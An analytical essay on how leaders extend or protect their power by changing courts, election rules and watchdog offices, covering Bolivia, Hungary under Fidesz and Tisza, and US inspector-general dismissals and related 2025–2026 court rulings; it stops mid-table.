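Bolivia's 2009 constitution limited presidents to two five-year terms. Evo Morales had already obtained a third by arguing that his first, under the previous constitution, did not count. In early 2016 he asked voters to let him run for a fourth and narrowly lost the referendum. His party insisted that he would be its candidate anyway, and in November 2017 the constitutional court abolished the limit.

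The judges held that term limits violated a right to political participation under international treaties that outranked the constitution. They also held that, although the limit appeared in four separate articles, the constitution's drafters had never really wanted it and had accepted it only as a political compromise. The same argument could be used to set aside almost any constitutional clause.

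Bolivians elect these judges by popular vote, but candidates first need the approval of two-thirds of the legislature. Morales's party dominated the legislature, so it controlled who could appear on the ballot and held much of the power to choose the judges. Versteeg and colleagues cite this as one reason the court came to answer largely to Morales.

Morales ran in October 2019 and claimed a first-round victory. The Organization of American States alleged manipulation of the count, although some researchers disputed its statistical evidence. Morales resigned on 10 November, after weeks of protests, a police mutiny and a call from the head of the armed forces for him to go. His term would have ended in January 2020, so the ruling did not extend his time in office. In 2023 the constitutional court reversed its position, and Morales could not run in 2025.

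Bukele's position is stronger than Morales's was in 2019. He had not lost a referendum on re-election, he won his second term by a huge margin, and his party then wrote indefinite re-election into the constitution. Nicaragua's Daniel Ortega followed the same sequence, with a court ruling in 2009 and an amendment abolishing term limits in 2014, and remained in power.

### Sixty attempts to stay

For a wider comparison, the survey by Versteeg and colleagues covers term limits that presidents reached from 2000 to August 2018. A president who reached more than one could be counted more than once. The researchers wrote a memo on each country, based on news reports and scholarship, describing whether the president had tried to stay in office, how, and with what result.

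The researchers had to judge what counted as a failed attempt. They excluded jokes and idle suggestions, and required either a formal step, such as a bill or a court case, or concrete action that caused serious public controversy. Zambia's Frederick Chiluba counts because he pushed for an amendment and withdrew his support the day before its introduction in parliament. Argentina's Cristina Fernández de Kirchner does not, because she never acted on her supporters' proposal.

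The study found 60 attempts, of which 40 succeeded. This table sorts them by main method.

| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Asking a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor whom the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 |
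| Total | 60 | 40 |

The 60 attempts to stay in office are about 26 percent of the 234 expired term limits in the survey, not the third given in its summary. By either figure, most presidents did not try to stay. None of those who did simply ignored the constitution, and in 46 of the 60 cases the leader had first come to power through a democratic election.

The court cases are too few to support a precise success rate. Two of the six, in Costa Rica and Guyana, would have helped former presidents rather than sitting ones. The other four, in Nicaragua, Burundi, Honduras and Bolivia, all count as successes, though Bolivia is doubtful because Morales resigned. Still, the presidents who got help from the courts needed little effort to get it, because they had to persuade only a few judges. El Salvador's ruling came too late for the study but fits the same pattern.

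Among attempts made by amendment, all 16 to abolish term limits succeeded, whereas 11 of the 15 to add a single term failed. Asking for more probably did not help in itself, since presidents strong enough to abolish a limit tended to do so and weaker ones asked for less.

In Colombia, where the president had not captured the Constitutional Court, the court stopped Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010, even though he was also highly popular. It was concerned partly that each extra term would let him appoint more of the officials who were supposed to check him. On this view, a term limit also protects the makeup of other bodies that review the president's actions.

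Public resistance defeated far more attempts to extend a president's time in office than courts did. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the national legislature over such plans. This resistance takes time to build, especially when it depends on an alliance of parties, unions, churches and students. In El Salvador, the final vote came less than six hours after proceedings began on 31 July.

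## Hungary from 2010 to 2026: several reviewing bodies changed, then an election lost

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament. Two-thirds of the members could amend or replace the constitution in one vote, without a referendum. Within about two years Fidesz had changed the courts, the election commission and the electoral system, whereas Bukele's party used a majority of that size mainly to change one court.

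The electoral law directly affected whether Orbán stayed in office, and the election commission did so almost as directly. The courts affected it indirectly, because they could strike down his laws and rule on election disputes, but Hungary had no prime ministerial term limit that a friendly court could reinterpret. Orbán won the next three elections with two-thirds of the seats each time, then lost in April 2026.

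### How Fidesz used its majority

| Year | Change | Lever |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Larger parties get more seats on the committee that nominates constitutional judges, where each party used to have one | Selectors |
| 2010 | Parliament ends the terms of the election commission's elected members early and chooses new ones | Removal |
| 2010 | The Constitutional Court loses most of its power to review budget and tax laws | Powers |
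| 2011 | The Constitutional Court grows from 11 judges to 15, with terms of 12 years instead of nine, and parliament takes over the choice of its president | Number of seats, selectors |
| 2011 | A new electoral law redraws every district and introduces "winner compensation" | Who votes where, and how votes become seats |
| 2012 | Ordinary judges must retire at 62 instead of 70 | Removal |

Under the old nominating rule, a governing party usually needed the support of at least one opposition party to nominate a Constitutional Court judge. After the change, Fidesz could nominate judges alone, and it already had the two-thirds vote needed to elect them. Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026) point out in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* that the later elections of judges were formally lawful but followed rules that Fidesz had written by itself. All three are lawyers at the Hungarian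 Helsinki Committee, a human rights group.

Fidesz gained more from its other changes because it first changed who selected the judges. By the formula from Roosevelt's case, adding four seats to a court of 11 creates a majority only if at least four sitting judges are already friendly. Fidesz didn't have to rely on those judges, because it could also fill every ordinary vacancy without the opposition. With the longer terms, a judge elected in one parliament could still be sitting three parliaments later.

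In autumn 2010 the Constitutional Court struck down the government's retroactive 98 percent tax on severance payments. Within weeks, parliament restricted the court's review of tax and budget laws to violations of a short list of rights. In 2013 Fidesz limited the court's review of constitutional amendments to questions of procedure, and that limit still applied when a different party held the majority.

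### Retirement as a way to remove judges

A sudden drop in the retirement age removes the oldest judges together, and whoever controls appointments fills all their seats at once. Hungary lowered the age from 70 to 62, forcing out well over 200 ordinary judges in 2012, nearly a tenth of the total and many of them in senior posts.

The government said it had lowered judges' retirement age by eight years to match the general pension age and to open posts to younger lawyers. In November 2012 the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted both aims but ruled that the measure was unlawful age discrimination. The change had come with almost no transition, and Hungary was about to raise the general pension age to 65.

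Parliament then set the judges' retirement age at 65, phased in over a decade, and offered the retired judges reinstatement or compensation. Former court leaders could return to their old positions only if those were vacant, and many took compensation instead. Most of the changes in court leadership therefore remained, even though the judges had won their case.

Fidesz removed András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, more directly after he criticised the government's plans for the judiciary. The new constitution renamed his court the Kúria and required its president to have five years' experience as a judge in Hungary, so Baka's 17 years at the European Court of Human Rights did not count. The European court later ruled that Hungary had removed him in retaliation for his criticisms, as The Bulwark's *What Does Hungary's New President Mean for Its Post-Orbán Future?* recounts.

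### Winner compensation, step by step

The 2011 law cut parliament from 386 seats to 199. Voters in 106 districts each elect one member, and party lists share the other 93 seats. Each voter has two ballots, one for a district candidate and one for a party list. The count works like this:

1. In each district, the candidate with the most votes wins in a single round.
2. The votes of every losing candidate go to that candidate's party and count again towards its list total. The older system did this too, to soften the advantage that districts give the largest party.
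3. The winner's party also gets a top-up, equal to the winner's votes minus the runner-up's votes, minus one. This is winner compensation.
4. Each party's list votes and transferred votes together determine its share of the 93 list seats.

Suppose a country has four districts of 100 voters and five list seats, and each voter supports the same party on both ballots. Party A wins three districts by 60 to 40 and loses the fourth by 45 to 55. As in Hungary, officials divide each party's total by one, two, three and so on, and a party gets a list seat for each of its results among the five largest.

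| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| List votes | 225 | 175 |
| Losing candidates' votes | 45 | 120 |
| Total without winner compensation | 270 | 295 |
| Winner compensation | 3 × 19 = 57 | 9 |
| Total with winner compensation | 327 | 304 |
| List seats without it | 2 | 3 |
| List seats with it | 3 | 2 |
| All nine seats without it | 5 | 4 |
| All nine seats with it | 6 | 3 |

Party A has 56 percent of the vote. Without winner compensation it gets five of the nine seats, also 56 percent. Winner compensation gives it a sixth seat and exactly two-thirds of the total, which in Hungary would let it rewrite the constitution alone. In 2014 winner compensation gave Fidesz six extra seats. Without them it would have had 127, short of the 133 it needed for two-thirds.

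The arithmetic is the same whichever party comes first. If A and B swapped votes, B would get the six seats.

The district lines favored Fidesz, which was strongest in the countryside. Kim Lane Scheppele, a Princeton sociologist who has long studied Hungarian law, reports in *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (2026) that some rural districts had as few as 30,000 voters while some city districts had up to 90,000. On those figures, a vote in the smallest districts counted three times as much as one in the largest. She adds that local mayors loyal to Fidesz bought votes and threatened to withhold state benefits from people who might stop supporting the party.

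### Four elections under the same law

| Election | Largest party | Its vote share | Its seat share | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Fidesz | 45% | 67% | 22 |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49% | 67% | 18 |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 68% | 14 |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53–54% | 71% | 17–18 |

The figures for 2014 and 2018 come from Washington Monthly's *How Viktor Orban Got Rolled by His Own Gerrymander* (2026), which also reports that Fidesz won 91 percent of the district seats in 2014 and 86 percent in 2018. In 2026 Tisza, a centre-right party led by the former Fidesz official Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats in the final count. Fidesz won 52, and the far-right Our Homeland won the remaining six.

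Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, calls the 2026 election result a mirror image of the previous one. The main opposition alliance won 37 percent of the vote but only 28 percent of the seats in 2022, and Fidesz won 38 percent of the vote but only 26 percent of the seats in 2026.

The 2011 election law seems to have mattered most for who could change the constitution, and only in 2014 might it have decided who governed. If the three parties that entered parliament in 2026 had shared all 199 seats in proportion to their votes, Tisza would have had about 108 to 110 seats and Fidesz about 78. Magyar would still have become prime minister, but without the 133 votes needed to amend the constitution, and Fidesz could have blocked any amendment, which takes 67 votes. In 2014, the same method would have given Fidesz about 93 seats, seven short of an ordinary majority. These figures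 are only a rough guide, because voters might have behaved differently under other rules.

### Why Fidesz lost

Fidesz finished about 15 points behind Tisza, a deficit that no plausible district map would have overcome. It is harder to explain why a party with so much control over the media, the state and the rules fell so far behind.

Economic hardship and scandal contributed heavily to Fidesz's defeat. The economy had stagnated since the pandemic, prices had soared, and the European Union was withholding billions of euros because of Hungary's breaches of the rule of law. Eurac Research's *A revolution at the ballot box?* describes how people got poorer while Orbán's circle built mansions, and how a presidential pardon in a child abuse case discredited Fidesz on one of its main issues. Fidesz campaigned on the war in Ukraine rather than on these issues.

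Magyar also knew how the electoral system worked. He spent two years touring the countryside, where earlier opposition leaders had rarely gone, and visited as many as eight villages in a day. Most other opposition parties withdrew to avoid splitting the vote, which matters a great deal when each district has only one round of voting. On election night Tisza led in 93 of the 106 districts. Magyar won a supermajority through the rural seats that had previously given Orbán his. The small districts that Fidesz had relied on needed fewer votes to change hands. Like the thinly spread districts in the American examples, they helped Fidesz only while it stayed ahead.

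Higher turnout explains only part of the fall in Fidesz's vote share in 2026. Turnout rose from 69.6 percent in 2022 to about 79 percent. If Fidesz had kept all its voters in an electorate of similar size, that rise would have cut its share from 54 percent to about 48. It won 38 percent, so roughly a fifth of its earlier voters must have stayed at home or switched. Ésik (2026), in *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán*, is therefore only partly right to argue that Fidesz kept its base and new voters simply outnumbered it.

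### The new majority changes the same bodies

Magyar took office with control of parliament but inherited officials whom Fidesz had chosen. President Tamás Sulyok's term ran until 2029, and Fidesz votes had put every constitutional judge on the court. Hungary's president cannot veto a bill outright, but he can return it to parliament once or send it to the Constitutional Court. Together, the president and the court could have delayed or blocked much of the government's programme.

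After Fidesz lost the election, officials it had chosen could still have forced a new one. The Budget Council, which included Fidesz appointees, could veto the state budget, and the president may dissolve parliament if it has not passed a budget by the end of March. Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary’s Constitution to dismantle Fidesz’s grip on power*, cites this risk as the reason for abolishing the council's veto.

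Tisza moved quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | The 16th amendment to the constitution limits prime ministers to eight years in a lifetime, counting past service |
| 22 June | The government publishes the 17th amendment and allows five days for comments |
| 13 July | Parliament passes it |
| 18 July | Sulyok signs it and loses office two days later |
| 27 July | Parliament elects Pál Sonnevend, a law professor, to the Constitutional Court |
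| August | Parliament elects Baka president of Hungary |
| 1 September | Four constitutional judges aged 70 or over lose their seats, including the court's president, Péter Polt |
| 15 September | Parliament elects five more constitutional judges |
| 2 November | The constitutional judges elect Sonnevend as their president |

One sentence of the 17th amendment ended President Sulyok's term. He signed it under protest, saying he had no legal choice but that removing officeholders this way "sets a negative precedent", according to The Straits Times' *Hungary’s Orban-allied president signs law change ending his term in office* (2026). If he had refused, parliament could have begun impeachment and had an acting president sign it. He also could not ask the Constitutional Court to review the amendment's content, because Fidesz had removed that power in 2013.

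### The case for changing captured bodies

Scheppele defends the removals. She told Gultasli in *Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary* that Orbán had used the law to protect his appointees, so a government that followed that law fully might never be able to undo his system. An impeachment of the president would have gone to the Constitutional Court, and only that court's judges could remove one of their own. In her view, democracy requires that power can change hands at the next election, and bodies designed to prevent that do not deserve protection just because their members were validly appointed.

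UnHerd's *Can Péter Magyar destroy Orbánism forever?* (2026) objects that impeachment was the only lawful way to remove a president, and that Magyar did not try it. The objection is stronger in principle than in practice, since judges chosen by Fidesz would have decided the case. But Tisza could have tried impeachment first and shown that it would not work. The budget argument is also weaker for removing Sulyok than for ending the council's veto, because without the veto the holdovers had lost their easiest way to bring about a dissolution.

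Parts of the amendment reduce the majority's own power. The Constitutional Court can again review tax and budget laws, and its judges elect their own president to a three-year term. New constitutional judges serve nine years instead of 12. Fewer laws need a two-thirds vote, so a later government with an ordinary majority could reverse more of what Tisza does.

### The case that this repeats the method

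The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, the Rule of Law Clinic at Central European University and Human Rights Watch all accept that Hungary needed to undo Fidesz's changes. Gizińska reports that they still object to using a one-off constitutional amendment to end one person's term, because any later majority that large could do the same. Fidesz calls the amendment "constitutional revenge".

Sulyok's removal resembles Baka's because in both cases a two-thirds majority rewrote the constitution to remove a particular official. The Bulwark argues that the cases differ because Baka was defending the courts, while Sulyok was serving the party that had captured them. That account of the two men is fair, but the distinction does little to limit parliament, since every new majority can describe its opponents' appointees as captured.

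The retirement age raises a similar problem, though a limit of 70 for constitutional judges had existed before Fidesz's reforms, whereas the limit of 62 for ordinary judges was new. Fazekas and her colleagues criticise the limit of 70 because it removes too few judges and selects them by age, which has nothing to do with capture. A loyalist of 60 would stay, while a more independent judge of 71 would have to leave. Fazekas and her colleagues would instead have ended the terms of every judge nominated by one party alone and given today's opposition a meaningful part in choosing the replacements.

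Tisza filled the Constitutional Court seats under the system it had inherited, and Sereg (2026), in *Alkotmánybíró-választások után*, reported that the opposition had no say. The Croatian broadcaster HRT's *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda* (2026) reported that parliament elected Sonnevend by 138 to 5 two days after his nomination, although it had 60 days to fill the seat. Fidesz boycotted the vote, and Amnesty International compared the haste to Orbán's methods. All five judges elected in September were also Tisza nominees, and each won by 137 to 6, as ma.hu's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új tagjait* (2026) reported.

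The amendment also limits members of parliament to 12 years' service, starting with the next election but counting past terms. The limit affects that election more directly than any of the changes to the courts. It bars 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from standing again, while Tisza entered parliament for the first time in 2026. Unlike Bukele, who removed a limit so that he could run again, Hungary's majority added one that disqualifies mostly its rivals, though it also bars some veterans of the older opposition.

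### Tests for telling repair from capture

The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe, has accepted that a country restoring the rule of law may sometimes end officials' fixed terms early. Fazekas and her colleagues list the Commission's conditions: a clear justification, broad consultation beforehand, a proportionate measure, and an independent procedure for choosing successors.

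The removals do badly on at least two of these. Consultation lasted five days, less than the eight that Hungarian law requires even for ordinary bills, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026). The majority alone chose the new judges. The official justification for removing the president was also thin, hardly going beyond a reference to the voters' "extraordinary authorisation". Fazekas and her colleagues think the government had a good justification available, because Sulyok had failed in his constitutional role, but should have set it out.

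Scheppele would instead allow a new government to break national law when doing so brings the country back into line with binding European law, as long as the government also limits its own power and leaves itself open to defeat at the next election. European courts would then supply a standard that neither Fidesz nor Tisza wrote. But European law is clearer on some questions, such as discrimination, than on how many constitutional judges a parliament may replace.

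Her test about limiting one's own power is easier to apply, and the 2026 changes give mixed results.

| Change | Effect on the present majority | Effect on its opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-year limit for prime ministers | Magyar can serve only one more full term | Orbán cannot return as prime minister |
| Court may review budget and tax laws | The court can strike down its budgets | They can benefit from the same check |
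| Constitutional judges choose their president | Parliament loses the choice | None directly |
| Fewer laws need two-thirds | Little change while it has two-thirds | A later Fidesz government could reverse more |
| Constitutional judges retire at 70 | It fills the vacant seats | They lose four judges they elected |
| President's term ends early | It elects the successor | They lose a president they elected |
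| 12-year limit for members of parliament | Little effect at the next election | 22 of Fidesz's 52 members cannot stand |

The changes to the court's powers look like repair because they help whoever loses the next election. The limit on members of parliament does not look like repair, and restoring the courts did not require it. The appointment of new judges looks only partly like repair. Replacing some of Fidesz's judges may have been necessary, but Tisza could have given the opposition a share in the nominations first, with a deadline or another safeguard against stalling.

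Scheppele also wants Hungary to return to proportional representation while Tisza still has the votes. This would be hard for Tisza, because the present law gives it the same advantage it once gave Fidesz. She has suggested restraining the Constitutional Court without dismissing any of its judges, by setting up a second court above it to check Hungarian laws against European standards. Parliament would still have to decide who would choose the new court's judges.

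### Where the dispute stands

Tisza nominated six of the 15 constitutional judges. Sonnevend needed the votes of more than half the members to become president, according to Népszava's *Kiírták a pályázatot, november 2-án választhat új elnököt az Alkotmánybíróság* (2026), so some judges elected under Fidesz must have supported him. He has said he wants to restore trust in the court, as Sereg (2026) reports in *Az Alkotmánybíróság új elnöke vissza akarja állítani a testület iránti bizalmat*.

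Around 70 percent of Hungarians supported removing Sulyok, but as in El Salvador, public support does not protect against what a majority may do later. Magyar has promised a new constitution, drafted with wide consultation and put to a referendum. When Baka was elected, he told parliament that a constitution made only for the current majority would repeat the old mistake.

Sulyok asked the Venice Commission in May to examine his case urgently, but it postponed the case to October and then postponed it again. The government has since added questions about how to draft the new constitution. The commission is due to adopt its opinion on 11 or 12 December 2026, according to Sereg (2026), in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*. The commission's opinions are not binding, and Sulyok has been out of office since July.

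## Inspectors general dismissed in 2020 and 2025

An inspector general in the United States audits and investigates a federal agency from the inside, then reports to the agency's head and to Congress. Unlike the officials Hungary's new majority replaced, inspectors general cannot delay a law or strike it down. Between elections, Congress can remove a president if a majority of the House votes to impeach and two-thirds of the Senate votes to convict, but it needs evidence to do so. Dismissing an inspector general therefore affects a president's tenure only indirectly, through the evidence Congress receives.

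Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978, four years after Richard Nixon resigned over Watergate. The president appoints about half of the roughly 70 inspectors general, with the Senate's consent, and agency heads or boards appoint most of the rest. The law requires the president to choose on integrity and ability, without regard to party. Very few inspectors general have a fixed term under the law.

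### The complaint about Ukraine

On 12 August 2019, an intelligence officer filed a complaint that Donald Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely election rival. Michael Atkinson, whom Trump had appointed as inspector general of the intelligence community, had 14 days to decide whether the complaint appeared credible and raised an "urgent concern". He decided that it did, and on 26 August he sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence.

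The law gave Maguire seven days to pass the complaint to the congressional intelligence committees. The Justice Department advised him that he did not have to, and he held it back. On 9 September Atkinson wrote to tell the committees that a complaint existed, but did not disclose its contents. The House opened an impeachment inquiry on 24 September and impeached Trump on 18 December. The Senate acquitted him on 5 February 2020.

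Atkinson found a complaint about Trump credible and told Congress about it. He did not rule on Trump's conduct, which the House then investigated and impeached him for. Congress might have learned of the matter anyway, since the officer who filed the complaint had already approached a House committee aide, and some senators were asking why the administration had frozen military aid to Ukraine. But without Atkinson's letter, the committees would have found it much harder to demand the complaint, because they would not have been officially told it existed.

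### April and May 2020

Two months after the acquittal, Trump began changing who ran the inspectors general's offices.

| Date in 2020 | Official | What Trump did | Chosen successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | Michael Atkinson, inspector general of the intelligence community | Removed him | Thomas Monheim, an intelligence agency lawyer, as acting head |
| 6 April | Glenn Fine, acting inspector general at the Defense Department | Named a different acting head | Sean O'Donnell, inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency, who kept that job too |
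| 1 May | Christi Grimm, acting head of the office at Health and Human Services | Nominated a permanent inspector general | Jason Weida, a federal prosecutor, whom the Senate never confirmed |
| 15 May | Mitch Behm, acting inspector general at the Transportation Department | Named a different acting head | Howard Elliott, who ran a safety agency in the same department |
| 15 May | Steve Linick, inspector general of the State Department | Removed him | Stephen Akard, a senior official in the same department, as acting head |

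The Senate had confirmed only Atkinson and Linick to the posts they lost, so only they were legally removed. Since 2008 the law had required a president to send Congress written reasons at least 30 days before such a removal. Fine and Behm were deputies temporarily filling vacancies, and both went back to being deputies. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 lets a president choose who temporarily fills a vacancy, without giving notice or reasons.

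Trump told the intelligence committees that he no longer had the fullest confidence in Atkinson. The next day he complained to reporters that Atkinson had taken a "fake report" to Congress. The removal came too late to affect the impeachment, but other inspectors general could still see it as a warning of what might happen if they sent a similar letter.

When Trump replaced Fine, Fine also lost his position as chair of a committee overseeing about $2 trillion in pandemic relief, because only a serving inspector general could hold it. His fellow inspectors general had chosen him for the job a week earlier. Trump gave no specific reason for replacing him, though he remarked that many inspectors general were left over from the Obama administration. Fine resigned within two months.

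In early April, Grimm's office had published a survey of 323 hospitals that described severe shortages of tests and protective equipment. Trump called it "Another Fake Dossier!" on Twitter and nominated Weida less than a month later. Grimm stayed in charge because a nominee does not take over until the Senate confirms them. President Biden later nominated her for the permanent post, and the Senate confirmed her in 2022.

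House Democrats said that Behm's office at the Transportation Department had been looking into whether Secretary Elaine Chao had favoured Kentucky, which her husband, Mitch McConnell, represented in the Senate. The administration gave no specific reason for replacing Behm. Elliott kept his job at the safety agency, so he reported to Chao while also being responsible for investigating her department.

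Linick had two open inquiries involving his boss, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo. One was into whether Pompeo had used staff for personal errands. The other was into an emergency declaration that had let the administration sell about $8 billion of arms, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, without waiting for Congress. Trump again cited a loss of confidence and said he had acted at Pompeo's request. Pompeo denied retaliating and said Linick had been undermining the department.

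Both inquiries continued after Linick's dismissal. In August 2020 his former office reported that the emergency declaration had been lawful but that the department had not fully assessed the risk to civilians. In April 2021 it reported that Pompeo and his wife had broken ethics rules by asking staff for personal favours. Voters had already removed Trump from office, so the second report came too late to inform their decision.

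The White House counsel defended the removals by arguing that the Constitution lets a president dismiss executive officials. The removals also had a precedent in 2009, when Barack Obama removed Gerald Walpin, the inspector general of the national service agency. Obama cited a loss of confidence in much the same words and put Walpin on leave at once. Walpin sued and lost.

This defence works well for the acting officials, since any president may fill a vacancy. It is weaker for Atkinson and Linick, because Trump himself linked Atkinson's removal to the complaint, and Linick lost his job at the request of the man he was investigating. The 30 days' notice protected neither, because the administration put both on leave immediately and installed successors before the notice period ended.

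### The 2022 amendment

Congress tightened the law in December 2022. The amended law, as quoted in Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* (2025), requires a president to give Congress "the substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" for removing an inspector general. It also restricts placing an inspector general on leave during the 30-day notice period, and generally requires an acting successor to come from the staff of an inspector general's office, which would have ruled out both Elliott and Akard.

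The amendment still did not limit the reasons for which a president could remove an inspector general. Under *for-cause protection*, an official can be removed only on stated grounds such as misconduct or neglect, and a court can check whether those grounds exist. The amendment required only that the president explain the removal to Congress. A president who wrote, in detail, that he disliked an inspector general's findings would have complied. The requirement would protect an inspector general only if the explanation embarrassed the president or led Congress to act.

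### Seventeen dismissals in one evening

On 24 January 2025, the fifth day of his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, nearly half of those whom presidents appoint. They learned from a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Trump had not notified Congress in advance or given it reasons for any individual dismissal.

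Trump told reporters that such dismissals were very common. The nearest precedent was in 1981, when Ronald Reagan dismissed every inspector general on taking office and later rehired several. However, the law did not require 30 days' notice at the time.

The White House called the people it had dismissed "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" (quoted in Government Executive, *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*, 2025). The description fits badly, because the group included several of Trump's own appointees. One was O'Donnell, whom Trump had used to displace Fine in 2020. Another was Eric Soskin, whom Trump had nominated as the permanent inspector general for transportation on the day he replaced Behm.

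The president did not need anyone's consent to dismiss the inspectors general. Charles Grassley, a senior Republican senator, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, wrote to ask for the reasons he had not given, but Republicans controlled both chambers and Congress did nothing to reverse the dismissals.

### *Storch v. Hegseth*

Eight of the 17 dismissed inspectors general, including Grimm, sued on 12 February 2025. Robert Storch of the Defense Department led the suit, which asked the court to declare the dismissals ineffective, order the agencies to let the plaintiffs work, and award back pay.

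The government answered that the law did not require the president to wait 30 days after notifying Congress, as Law360 (2025) reported. It also argued that the limits were unconstitutional. Soskin sided with the government, although he had lost his own job in the same purge. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025), he argued that presidents may remove officials at will by default and that the few exceptions do not cover inspectors general. America First Legal, the conservative group that helped file his brief, added that reinstating the plaintiffs would make executive officials less accountable.

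Judge Ana Reyes ruled on 24 September 2025. "President Trump violated the IGA. That much is obvious," she wrote of the Inspector General Act, in words that The Washington Times (2025) reported. She nevertheless refused to reinstate anyone, for these reasons:

1. A court may order reinstatement only if the plaintiffs have suffered irreparable harm, meaning an injury that money cannot make good later.
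2. The law entitled the inspectors general to 30 days' notice, so what they had lost was at most 30 days in office.
3. Thirty days of lost work is not irreparable.
4. If they returned, Trump could send Congress the notice and reasons and lawfully dismiss them a month later.

She had raised the last point with the plaintiffs in March, asking what reinstatement would achieve if they might spend those 30 days on leave. She also wrote in her opinion that the missing notice was "a statutory violation, not a structural breach", and that the plaintiffs "deserved better from their government".

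Her reasoning is sound about what the plaintiffs lost, but the notice is meant mainly for Congress, which was not a plaintiff. Congress lost a month in which to question the inspectors general while they still had access to their files, and it never received the case-by-case explanations. A group of senators filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs, but the test for irreparable harm concerned harm to the dismissed officials. Reinstating them for a month would at least have forced the president to write eight specific explanations or change his mind.

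The limited remedy also weakens the law as a deterrent. If the plaintiffs win pay for the 30 days, each will get about a month's salary from the Treasury. An administration that wants an inspector general gone immediately might consider that cheap. The plaintiffs could ask for more by arguing that an unlawful dismissal never took effect, but Reyes's reasoning about reinstatement suggests they would get the smaller sum.

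Reyes left back pay undecided and put the case on hold until the Supreme Court ruled on a related dismissal. After that ruling, the parties filed a joint report on 13 July 2026. A week later she told both sides to request a conference on their planned motions for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) and to schedule it for the week of 24 August. By then, the inspectors general had won no relief in the 18 months since losing their jobs.

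### *Slaughter*: dismissal at will

Reyes had been waiting for the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which concerned the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the law let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, including Rebecca Slaughter. He cited none of those grounds and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

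The Court ruled six to three for Trump on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, that officials who use this power act on the president's behalf, and that he cannot be responsible for them unless he can dismiss them. The commission writes binding rules, judges cases and sues on behalf of the United States, all of which the Court counted as executive. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which had upheld the same protection from dismissal in 1935, after Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a commissioner.

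This argument centred on accountability, with officials answering to the president and the president answering to the people. Roberts supported it with Alexander Hamilton's view that a single executive gives the public a better chance of "discovering with facility and clearness the misconduct of the persons they trust". Hamilton's view is a good reason not to hide responsibility inside a committee, but a poor reason to let a president dismiss, without explanation, the officials whose job is to discover misconduct.

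It is unclear how far the ruling applies to inspectors general. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. Inspectors general might fall outside that description because they mostly examine their own agencies. But they also investigate contractors and can subpoena private records. Reyes had also already written that the president's authority to remove them was undisputed. A new law giving them full for-cause protection would probably fail in court.

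The notice requirement has a better chance of being upheld, since it delays a dismissal and makes the president explain it but does not forbid it. The back pay claim may depend on whether the requirement is constitutional. In *Myers v. United States*, the 1926 case on which Roberts relied most heavily, a dismissed postmaster also sued for back pay, and he lost because the Court found the limit on his removal unconstitutional. But that limit required the Senate's consent to the dismissal, a much heavier restriction than requiring an explanation.

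In *Slaughter*, the Court also left several groups of officials for later cases. They include judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court, and "inferior officers", who work under a superior appointed by the president. The second group matters here because agency heads appoint some inspectors general, and the Court did not decide whether Congress may still protect such officials from dismissal or whether the president may dismiss them directly. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor predicted chaos for the lower courts that must resolve these questions.

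### *Cook*: why the Federal Reserve was different

On the same day, the Supreme Court let Lisa Cook remain a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, while she fought her dismissal (*Trump v. Cook*, 2026). Governors serve 14-year terms and can lose office only "for cause". In August 2025 another official accused Cook of falsely claiming two homes as her main residence on mortgage documents in 2021, before she joined the bank. Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!" and purported to dismiss her five days later.

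Five justices refused to let the dismissal take effect. Roberts, again writing for the majority, distinguished the Federal Reserve from other agencies by its history. The country's first national banks, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, were largely free of presidential control because the founders feared that politicians would manipulate money for short-term gain. The Federal Reserve also sets its own budget, and the regional banks within the system are privately owned.

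The Court did not fully define "cause", but it required a substantial one. Whether a reason is good enough depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the official's duties. The question is whether the official is really unfit or whether the president simply wants a "more congenial" replacement. The Court also decided the following points:

- Judges may review the president's reasons.
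- Before a dismissal, a governor must receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. Trump's post did not provide these.
- A court may keep a governor in office while the case continues. Otherwise a president could win in practice merely by dismissing someone and litigating slowly.

| | Inspectors general | Trade commissioners | Federal Reserve governors |
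|---|---|---|---|
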